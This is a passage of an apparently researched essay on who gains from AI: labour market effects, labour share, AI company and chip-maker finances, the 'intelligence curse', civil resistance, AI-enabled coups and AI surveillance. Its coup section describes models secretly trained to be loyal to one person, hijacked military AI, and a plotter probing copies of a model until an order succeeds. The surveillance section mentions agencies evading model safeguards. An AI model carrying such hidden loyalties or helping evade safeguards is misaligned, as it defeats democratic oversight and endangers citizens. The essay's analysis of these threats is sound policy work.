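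Experienced workers did much better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 growing by about 10% in the same exposed occupations. The declines were largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. So AI may so far have been fairly good for people with an established career and bad for those trying to start one, who also have less savings and less bargaining power with employers.

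Researchers disagree about how much of this AI caused. Exposed jobs often need a degree, and graduates may have struggled for other reasons. When the payroll researchers controlled for the share of people in each occupation who had been to college, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Further controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites research led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, who found that conditions for entry-level workers in exposed jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT was released.

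The Danish data give a different reason to doubt that chatbots are replacing beginners. If they were, the firms that use them should have cut back the most. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. AI could still be responsible if firms stopped hiring because they expected to use it soon, or lost business to rivals that already did. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones.

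Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warnings and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. AI probably explains some of the 19%, though perhaps much less than all of it. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms, and the gap looks smaller in national surveys.

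### A smaller share for labour

American workers received 53.0% of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. It was 54.6% in the second quarter of 2025 and averaged 55.6% over the decade so far, according to Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*. By the first quarter of 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had it at 53.7%. (In September, statisticians revised the underlying data back to 2021, so some of the latest drop may come from the revision.)

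Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.1%, while hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. If an hour of work produced $100 and paid $54 a year ago, it now produces $102.10 and pays about $54.54, so the worker received about a quarter of the extra $2.10.

The labour share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, so AI cannot account for all of the decline. Companies with enormous profits and few employees can also lower the share without making any worker poorer. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 and pays $540 of it to workers. New AI and chip companies then add $20 of output and pay $2 in wages. The labour share drops from 54% to 53.1%, although nobody's pay has fallen. Even so, workers become less able to compete with owners of capital for things such as land, housing or political influence.

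Whether AI has raised productivity is also uncertain. The economist Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that national statistics were starting to show gains from AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* cautions that data-centre spending could explain the economic growth instead, and notes that Brynjolfsson, who shares Imas's view, co-founded an AI consulting firm. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no better than the average since 1947.

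### Firms that use AI

If AI makes employees faster and their pay doesn't rise, their employers should be earning more, but there is little good evidence on whether they are. Humlum and Vestergaard had financial records for Danish firms only up to 2022, so they couldn't test this. They cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) in which firms had widely adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or productivity. The startup trial described earlier found large gains in revenue, but only among young companies and over a few weeks. Competition may also lead employers to pass the savings on to customers, as it does with freelancers' logos.

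Large organisations clearly buy more AI than smaller customers do. The research firm Sacra reports that 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. That is almost ten thousand times the average for the company's smaller customers, around 40 million of them, who paid about $230 each.

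These figures fit the very uneven AI spending that Ramp and the Atlanta Fed found among American businesses. They probably overstate how excluded small firms are, because some of Anthropic's biggest customers are presumably software companies that sell AI products to smaller firms. Spending also isn't the same as profit, because a company that buys $2 million of AI may get less than $2 million of value from it.

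### AI companies and where their revenue goes

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, based on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

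Much of the money goes to suppliers of computing power. Sacra puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue went on these, up from 48 cents a quarter earlier. That spending covers both training new models and running current ones. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic blamed a loss on $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Short-term contracts cost significantly more than long-term ones, and a company that urgently needs chips is in a poor position to negotiate.

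Customers and employees also got some of the money. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. The company pays employees partly in shares, so they gain partly as owners of capital, which few other workers can do. Without this share-based pay and the donation charge, its operating margin would have been 15%.

The operating loss suggests that Anthropic isn't yet keeping much of the value its models create, but its investors have still gained. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, ahead of OpenAI's $852 billion in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November it was reportedly seeking a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. That would be a rise of at least $535 billion in about six months, almost three times what American users are thought to gain from all AI tools in a year. The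 gain would only be on paper, and could disappear if investors changed their minds.

Most of Anthropic's much larger net loss of $23.3 billion also came from its rising valuation. The company has sold convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As the shares become more valuable, Anthropic owes the noteholders more, and it must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Much of the net loss was therefore a gain for the noteholders.

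Investors' confidence also gives Anthropic control over far more resources than its profits would. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit, and had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this within a year, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term computing with its own dedicated capacity, which could let it keep more of its revenue, but it will owe the money even if its growth stalls.

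### Chips, and the companies that own them

The clearest profits so far are at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and about 93% of the revenue came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It kept 56 cents of every dollar as profit, while Anthropic had an operating loss of about 3 cents. At that rate Nvidia would earn $261 billion in a year, which is more than the estimated consumer surplus of every AI user in the United States. (Nvidia sells worldwide, however, and the surplus estimate leaves out users in other countries.)

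If a cloud company received 58 cents of each dollar that customers pay Anthropic and spent half of that on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would make about 16 cents of profit. The real amount is unknown, partly because Google and Amazon, which have supplied most of Anthropic's computing, also design their own chips.

More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It is harder to tell how much these companies earn from AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that they use their chips to rent out computing power, develop their own models and improve products such as search and advertising, and that it is unclear which use is the largest. Google and Meta have credited AI with recent growth in their advertising, and any profit from that growth would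 be a return on AI that isn't reflected in chatbot prices.

Ownership of AI computing power is easier to estimate than profit from AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022. These figures rest partly on analysts' estimates and press reports, and joint ventures make it unclear who owns some data centres. The rise since early 2024 still suggests that ownership is becoming more concentrated.

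The companies that make the best-known assistants own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, the chip used as the standard unit, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both rented nearly all of it. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to run models for its customers. Divided equally among its users, who number around a billion, that half comes to one H100 for every 1,150 people, although heavy users and businesses surely get much more.

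A citizen who rents an assistant may therefore be renting from a company that itself rents buildings and chips. These arrangements are changing quickly. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's competitors.

### Gains by group

| Group | What it has gained so far | What the gain could pay for | Quality of the evidence |
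|---|---|---|---|
| American users | About $183 billion a year in consumer surplus | Little directly, because most of it is convenience, knowledge and saved time | Good that users benefit; weak on the amount |
| Workers on average | No measurable rise in pay in Denmark by late 2024 | Nothing extra | Strong, but already old |
| Young workers in exposed American jobs | A loss: employment 19% below that of their peers | Less saving and less bargaining power | Strong on the decline; disputed on the cause |
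| Firms that use AI | Unclear | Investment and lobbying, if profits have risen | Weak |
| Anthropic and its investors | An operating loss of $567 million in a quarter, but a valuation approaching or above $1 trillion | Data centres, staff and better models | Strong on the accounts; the valuation may not last |
| Nvidia and its shareholders | $65.3 billion of profit in a quarter | Almost anything | Strong |
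| Largest owners of AI computing | 71% of the world's capacity, up from 63% | Control of infrastructure and rent from AI companies | Fair on ownership; weak on profits from AI |
| American owners of capital in general | A larger share of business income, as labour's share fell to 53.0% | Further assets | Strong on the share; weak on AI's role |

The groups overlap. A tenant with a pension probably owns a tiny piece of Nvidia, and an Nvidia engineer uses ChatGPT. The rows can't be added up, because the same dollar may be counted as revenue for Anthropic, then for a cloud company, and then for Nvidia. The shareholder's profit is also a different kind of gain from the American user's surplus, which isn't money.

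### How users can gain most while ownership becomes more concentrated

Users can benefit greatly from AI even as assets become more concentrated. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, and each values it at $30 a month more than they pay. Their surplus is $36 billion a year. If the provider makes $2 a month in profit from each user, it earns $2.4 billion a year, and users get 94% of the total gain.

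But that gain is $360 a year for each user. If ten people own half of the company, each of them gets $120 million a year, which they can save. After ten years, each owner has $1.2 billion as well as shares in the company, while a typical user has had $3,600 worth of better letters, quicker answers and free evenings. The user may be happier and has good reason to keep using the product, but only the owners can use their gain to buy a newspaper, a data centre or four thousand flats.

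Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3% of the total benefit from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Some of those innovators still became extremely rich, because the total benefit was huge and few people shared that 3%. So the finding that consumers get most of the value from AI, even if correct, doesn't address the sceptics' worry about who ends up with the assets.

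The gap also tends to widen, because a company can spend this year's profit on chips that will earn more next year, while most consumer surplus disappears as people enjoy it. Epoch AI estimates that the industry invests nearly $1 trillion a year. Some consumer surplus lasts, such as a skill the tenant learns or a repair the landlord has to make, and that part could add to a citizen's power.

Users could in principle pool some of what they gain. If 115 million Americans each put $1 a month into a common fund, it would receive about $1.4 billion a year, enough to hire many lawyers. But somebody would have to persuade them all to join, and they would then have to agree on how to spend the money. Nvidia's shareholders did not have to organise to receive $28.1 billion in share buybacks and dividends in a single quarter.

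## Whether rulers still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers

The sceptical argument assumes that governments and companies can do without citizens' cooperation. People can refuse to work, pay taxes or fight, which gives them power even if they own nothing. If AI makes this assumption true, they will lose that power, and their AI assistants would have to make up for the loss.

### Why governments build schools

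L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI makes capital a substitute for almost any kind of human work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all paid work. L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine, who later reworked the essay for *The Intelligence Curse* with Luke Drago.)

At present, even very rich people find talent hard to buy. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded, and it had better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Gifted people are rare, outsiders can't easily recognise them, and many care more about their work than about pay. Anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies of a gifted AI, and none of them will leave for a more interesting project. Rich people would therefore be able to achieve more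 with their money than they can now, while talented people without money would achieve less.

L Rudolf L then gives three reasons why modern states treat their citizens as well as they do. Moral ideas have changed since the Enlightenment, and rich societies can afford to help people. States also have a selfish reason, because they need skilled workers, scientists who can think freely and consumers with money to spend to compete with other states. AI would make help more affordable and might change moral ideas in either direction, but it would remove most of the selfish reason. Feudal lords took as much as they could from their peasants but needed them alive. L Rudolf L expects that the state would have no such need for people whose work AI can do, so they would be irrelevant to it rather than exploited by it.

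*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to public spending. Suppose that educating a child costs $150,000 and raises the tax she pays over her life by $250,000. The government then gains from funding her schooling, even if ministers don't care about education. If AI does the work she would have trained for, the extra tax might be only $20,000, and the government would get a better return from a data centre. It might still fund her schooling because parents vote or because ministers care about education, but it would lose money by doing so. Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to discourage generosity, since a government that pays a large basic income has less to spend on AI than a rival that doesn't.

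### Countries that live on oil

Much of the evidence for this prediction comes from countries that get most of their income from oil or minerals. These countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil needs only enough people to pump and ship it. It gains little by educating the rest, and they have little money with which to make demands.

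Drago and Laine think that taxes on AI companies could fund governments the way oil does in oil states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to look like those of oil states, though this would show only where governments get their money, not how they use it.

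Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much this can vary. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

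Eibl and Hertog explain such differences mainly by fear. Rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise kept the money. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who has bought off the public can return to repression later, and AI could help the state detect and crush a revolt. If Omanis got hospitals because the sultan feared them, the point about AI and revolt is the most important part of Drago and Laine's argument, since people who are no longer valuable as taxpayers still have leverage as long as they can threaten the government.

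Political scientists also dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared countries in 2001 and found that it did. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over many decades, in some cases from before they had an oil industry, and found that growing reliance on resources generally didn't make a country more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy only after the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised their oil industries and their governments began to keep far more of the money.

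If Ross and Andersen are right, who receives the revenue matters more than how much there is. A government that owned its AI companies might then need its taxpayers less than one that left the profits with private shareholders. This would weaken the case for public ownership of AI as a protection for citizens, although private owners could use the same profits to buy political influence.

Existing democracies seem to be safer. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it discovered oil. But AI could be worse than oil for citizens. Oil runs out or loses its market, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, whereas AI keeps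 improving. Even the richest oil states have also had to hire clerks, police and soldiers, whose work AI might be able to do.

### Incomes when machines do all the work

In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel work out what full automation would do to inequality. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and get better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because saving by the rich also raised wages. When the rich bought more hammers, there were only so many workers to use them, so each extra hammer was worth less and the workers' labor became more valuable. Once robots can use the hammers, saving no longer has this effect, and nearly all income goes to owners of capital.

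The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital paid equally well, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would be of little use in a robot economy. Company shares, which would pay well in such an economy, are owned more unequally than wealth as a whole, with a coefficient of over 0.9.

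Trammell and Patel use a Gini coefficient of 0.95 to illustrate where income inequality might settle. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Even 0.95 assumes that everyone then saves at the same rate and earns the same return. If a landlord's capital grew by 10% a year and a tenant's by 5%, the ratio of the landlord's capital to the tenant's would quadruple in thirty years, and the tenant would have no wage to help them catch up.

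Even so, they think a democracy would find it easier to redistribute income than it does now. Governments hold back from taxing high earners partly to avoid discouraging work, which wouldn't matter if nobody worked, and voters tend to think inherited income is less deserved than wages. The main difficulty is that owners can invest elsewhere. If an investor with equal capital in two countries puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return. At a 100% return, which a robot economy might produce, this would happen in less than a year.

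L Rudolf L doubts that voters would choose large-scale redistribution. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes the big reductions of the past to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever to deliberate policy. Total war and revolution have depended on large numbers of people being willing to fight, so automation could remove these causes of greater equality too.

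### Other ways to stay needed

People might go on paying for human teachers, nurses and musicians even when machines could do the job. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want a human teacher, but nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the school. That doesn't seem to follow, because rich people could still spend a lot on human company and care. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 and pays workers $530 of it. If automation raises output to $20,000 and workers' share falls to 5%, all of it from personal services, they earn $1,000, almost twice as much as before. But they would have less leverage, because a strike would interrupt services such as tennis coaching, whereas before it could threaten the electricity supply.

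Powerful groups might also come into conflict with one another. Retailers, advertisers and phone makers earn their money from ordinary customers and would suffer if those customers became poor, while makers of chips, electricity and robots could do well by selling to other companies. Retailers might therefore support a basic income, which could make them useful allies for citizens, but they would grow weaker as their customers did. New shortages, for example of rare minerals, would also make some of today's rich people richer and others poorer. But power stations and mines are capital too, so these conflicts may only decide which owners win.

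Voting is a better protection, because a vote counts the same whether or not anyone needs the voter's work. L Rudolf L calls democracy the best thing in people's favour, but adds that only about 13% of the world's population live in liberal democracies. Some scholars think democracy spread because industry gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise. If so, democracy might not survive if workers lose that power.

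Trammell and Patel answer that real power can also come from being "sufficient for destruction". They would like to spread just enough of this power to give everyone a say in how laws are written. They compare this to going to the gym, which people had to do to stay fit once physical work disappeared, but they don't describe a political equivalent of the gym. A threat strong enough to worry a government with a robot army could also kill a great many people if one disturbed person carried it out.

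Votes matter only if the losers of an election leave office and officials obey the winners. That has depended on what people with weapons were willing to do.

### When soldiers stop obeying

In the past, changes in weapons have altered whom rulers needed. Drago and Laine describe research by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world's shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could have good weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, so armies grew, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell.

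*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) provides modern evidence on what happens when soldiers refuse. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly helped cause the result. By that standard, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

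When a government met a campaign with violence, defections by its security forces more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders as defections, not individual desertions. Such breakdowns happened in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

So refusal by soldiers seems to help a great deal, but almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns managed without it on this scale. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants and other civilians may have changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. They also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect. The data can't fully separate cause from effect, because soldiers may abandon a government once they see it's losing. The success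 rates are probably too high, because governments crushed some campaigns before anyone recorded them.

Campaigns have become less successful since then. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the data to 628 campaigns up to 2019, with a slightly different definition of success.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
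| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

Today's AI can't have caused this fall, which came before it. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements mattered more. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Campaigns also relied too much on demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than general strikes do.

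Assistants might help with both problems, by finding more supporters and by doing the paperwork for a long strike. But large movements tend to win because they include, or win over, people who can withhold cooperation that the government relies on. Serbian security forces refused to shoot demonstrators in 2000. White business owners in South Africa publicly supported the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan, unions or professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime in 2019.

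### A coup without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could take this protection away even in established democracies. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to carry out the coup and officials to run the country afterwards. With AI systems loyal to one person, a coup leader could do without either. Strikes against the new government would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could later replace even the allies who had helped.

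An army wouldn't have to be fully automated for this to work. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Suppose a plotter needs three battalions out of twenty, and each has a 5% chance of joining, independently of the others. The plotter would get at least three only about one time in thirteen. If three battalions consisted of robots that always obeyed the plotter, persuasion would no longer be an obstacle, even though 85% of the army was still human. (Real soldiers don't decide independently. They watch one another, which is why coup leaders work so hard to look as if they have already won.)

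Forethought describes several ways in which machines could come to obey one person or a small group. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow his orders, and during a war scare the army could rush the machines into service before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, then have it build the same loyalty into later models, including ones the army buys without knowing about it. Or a small group with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over machines the army already has.

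Forethought was writing about AI much more capable than that of 2025. It doesn't expect such loyalty by default, because people will press for military AI that follows the law. L Rudolf L is unsure whether automation would make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to go along with a coup, but engineers can use software to limit who may command the machines, while today's limits depend partly on custom. This could be an improvement if someone other than the commander controlled the software.

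The same change would affect ordinary government. Officials who think an order is improper can delay carrying it out, tell a journalist or resign. An election official can refuse to change a result. Forethought worries most about replacing people with AI in bodies like electoral commissions, whose purpose is to restrain the government.

### What an assistant adds to a strike

A rough measure of a strike's force is the share of a country's output that depends on people, multiplied by the share of those people who stop work. If 80% of output depends on people and a quarter of them strike, the country loses 20% of its output. Suppose that AI assistants later make organising so easy that three-quarters of workers join, but that only 10% of output still depends on people. The country then loses 7.5%. Even if every worker joined, it would lose only 10%, half as much as in the first strike.

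An AI assistant can help citizens use their leverage but can't restore it once it is lost. For now they have plenty, since American workers still receive slightly over half of the value of what businesses produce.

The calculation fails if everything else depends on the few remaining human tasks. If machines ran a whole country except for the work of 5,000 grid engineers, those engineers could stop almost everything and would have more leverage than any union has today. But a government could pay 5,000 people extremely well, and the tenant probably wouldn't be one of them. The engineers would also have to expect that someone was trying to automate their jobs.

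Tenants with jobs have some leverage over a landlord who depends on rent, because a rent strike costs the landlord money. If they lose their jobs to AI and can't pay, they have no rent to withhold, and the landlord may do better by selling the land for a data centre.

Similarly, AI assistants can help citizens encourage soldiers to refuse orders, but this has no effect once weapons can operate without soldiers. An assistant can help protesters write to soldiers, find out which units come from their own region and explain to a conscript what the law says about firing on a crowd. A conscript with an assistant might also ask it whether an order was legal.

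### Machines that refuse

Law-following AI, which Forethought recommends for the military, could partly replace soldiers and officials who refuse orders as a check on rulers. It wouldn't fear a court martial or need a salary, and independent testers could check its behaviour in thousands of simulated crises before the army used it.

Unclear law remains the main difficulty. Suppose a president declares an emergency, the legislature says he has no power to do so, and the courts haven't ruled yet. Forethought considers several ways to tell an AI what to do in such cases and finds a danger in each. If the AI tries to carry out the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power, because they may have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. If it follows the judgment of a court or committee, that body could take over the country. Today, if a supreme court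 declared itself the government, the army would probably ignore it, but an AI trained to defer to the court wouldn't. If the AI relies on its own reading of the law, someone may find a loophole that the AI accepts but no human would.

Forethought most firmly recommends testing the rules and the models on a huge number of strange and controversial cases. This would catch many mistakes, but it can't determine who should make the final decision.

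The law may also be bad. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people who tried to flee, so a machine that strictly obeyed the law would have been a weaker check on the regime than the guards who held their fire in 1989. Patel suggests that AIs should have morals of their own. This deals with the problem, but it lets whoever trains the AI choose its morals. An AI company that could make every soldier in the country refuse an order would have power over the government that voters had not given it.

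Soldiers also decide individually whether to obey. If 10,000 of them receive a terrible order, some will probably refuse and others may follow their example, whereas 10,000 drones running the same model will probably all do the same thing. A plotter with private access to that model could test the order on a copy, with different justifications, until one worked. Testing it on human soldiers would reveal the plan to some of them. Buying models from several independent developers, as Forethought recommends, would make the machines less uniform, though developers who use similar training methods may produce models with similar weaknesses.

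Some of Forethought's other ideas would keep people in positions where they can refuse orders. Senior officers could be allowed to command large groups of autonomous weapons only through human subordinates, each in charge of a few. More speculatively, a law could forbid such weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising. Both rules would make an army slower or more expensive, and a government could repeal them. But the ban would at least be easy to monitor, because if armed robots appeared on the streets during a general strike, everyone, including the human soldiers, would see them before anyone gave the order to fire.

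## Automated surveillance and weapons against citizens with AI

Automated enforcement means surveillance, policing or military force that machines carry out with few or no human agents. A government that wanted to stop a general strike would probably try to find the organisers before sending people or robots to clear the streets. So far, AI has made surveillance much cheaper, but police officers are still needed to make arrests.

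### The cost of watching every camera

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel estimates the cost of using AI to look at footage from every security camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and 10 cents per million tokens, the price of using a fairly good open-weight model.

1. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies about 3.15 million frames.
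2. At 1,000 tokens each, those frames come to 3.15 billion tokens.
3. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing them costs about $315.
4. For 100 million cameras, the total is about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

Patel gives no source for the number of cameras, and his total cost is proportional to it. He also leaves out the notes the model would write. If it wrote 50 tokens about each frame at 40 cents per million, the cost would rise by a fifth. Someone could also cross a street unseen in the ten seconds between frames, and processing one frame per second would cost ten times as much. But most cameras show an empty corridor or car park for most of the day. If ordinary motion-detection software let the AI skip 19 frames out of 20, his total would fall to about $1.6 billion.

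Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year. Epoch AI uses an illustrative rate of threefold a year.

| Yearly change in price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times cheaper | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| Three times cheaper | $31.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| No change | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |

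The price trend makes little difference to whether the American government could afford this, since even $31.5 billion is less than half a per cent of its annual spending.

Getting the pictures would be harder, because many cameras belong to shops, landlords and homeowners, who would have to connect them to a government system. Somebody would also have to act on what the AI reported. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a false alarm on one frame in a million would mean 864,000 false alarms a day, roughly one for every police officer in the country.

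But a government doesn't need to watch everything. At Patel's price and frame rate, AI could process footage of a six-hour demonstration from 500 cameras around a square for $108. A landlord with 200 lobby cameras could process a year of footage for $63,000, or about $3,000 with motion detection, and find out which tenants had been meeting.

A tenant can use the same model at the same price, and $20 would cover 200,000 frames, or about 23 days of footage from one camera. But the tenant has no access to the other cameras and no authority to stop the people they show. The advantage in surveillance comes mostly from data and legal authority, which a cheaper or better assistant doesn't supply, whereas in litigation the richer side can gain by buying more computing power.

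### A staff of inspectors

Barak (2026), in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, worries more that AI could replace the people who used to do the watching. Authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, 1% of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. The same share of the American population would be about 3.4 million people, any of whom might leak a document or warn a friend. AI agents could do this work without leaking or disobeying. Barak points out that this wouldn't require robots or AI as clever as a Nobel laureate, because governments already have police to enforce their decisions.

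He imagines AI replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. Its leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Each AI agent might behave perfectly well without any information showing that someone chose its case for political reasons. A human inspector who reads the news might notice that everyone she investigated that month had donated to the opposition.

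Selective auditing is a problem for the law-following AI that Forethought recommends, because each audit could be lawful on its own and the abuse would lie only in the choice of whom to audit. Somebody would have to compare cases to detect it. If the agency audited 10% of one party's donors and 0.5% of other taxpayers with similar returns, an outside auditor with the records could easily spot the pattern, and the auditor's own AI could check for it every night. Automation could make the abuse easier to prove than it was with human inspectors, but only if the agency had to hand over its records.

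Barak, who works at OpenAI, hopes that AI companies can detect such misuse. He argues that mass surveillance has to be large to be useful, so an agency would have to get around a model's safeguards repeatedly without anyone noticing. A reader objected that the surveillance might look like ordinary data analysis, particularly in classified work where the company keeps no data, and thought even a 50% chance of OpenAI preventing it would be a stretch. The objection seems right for classified work, and an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no provider watching.

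### What agencies already use

The best-documented recent example is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which received a large funding increase in July 2025. Its agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people's faces on the street and look for a match. The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

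Castillo's *Eyes Everywhere* cites a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago alleging that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026. People can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the images for 15 years, even those of citizens. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says it has formal privacy oversight and strict limits on how agents use the data.

ICE also subscribes to Penlink, a service that shows which phones were in a chosen area and where they went afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the authorities need a warrant to get such location data from phone companies. ICE's lawyers argue that the agency doesn't need one when it buys the data from a vendor. A bill to close this gap passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up.

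ICE had 12 AI applications in use by October 2026 and was building a common data and AI layer to connect its enforcement systems, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) describes plans to move election data into ELITE, an app that the software company Palantir made to help ICE find immigrants. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE let new employees use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app.

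Human agents still have to stop and detain people, and the new employees suggest that ICE is adding staff rather than replacing them. A WIRED investigation, summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, found that Mobile Fortify can't reliably verify who someone is. Even so, ICE plans to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to Cox's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026). ICE would then have many more people to act on the information in its databases.

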